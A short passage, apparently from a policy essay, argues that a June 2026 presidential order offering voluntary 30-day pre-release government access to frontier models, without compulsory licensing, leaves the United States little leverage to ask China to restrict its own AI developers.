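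The United States has not restricted its own companies as a consolidation regime would require. Under a presidential order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before releasing them. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, and Brookings notes that it does not specify whether officials would use that time to test the models for danger. Until Washington is willing to stop American companies from training frontier models outside an authorised project, it has little to offer China in return for restricting Chinese companies in the same way.
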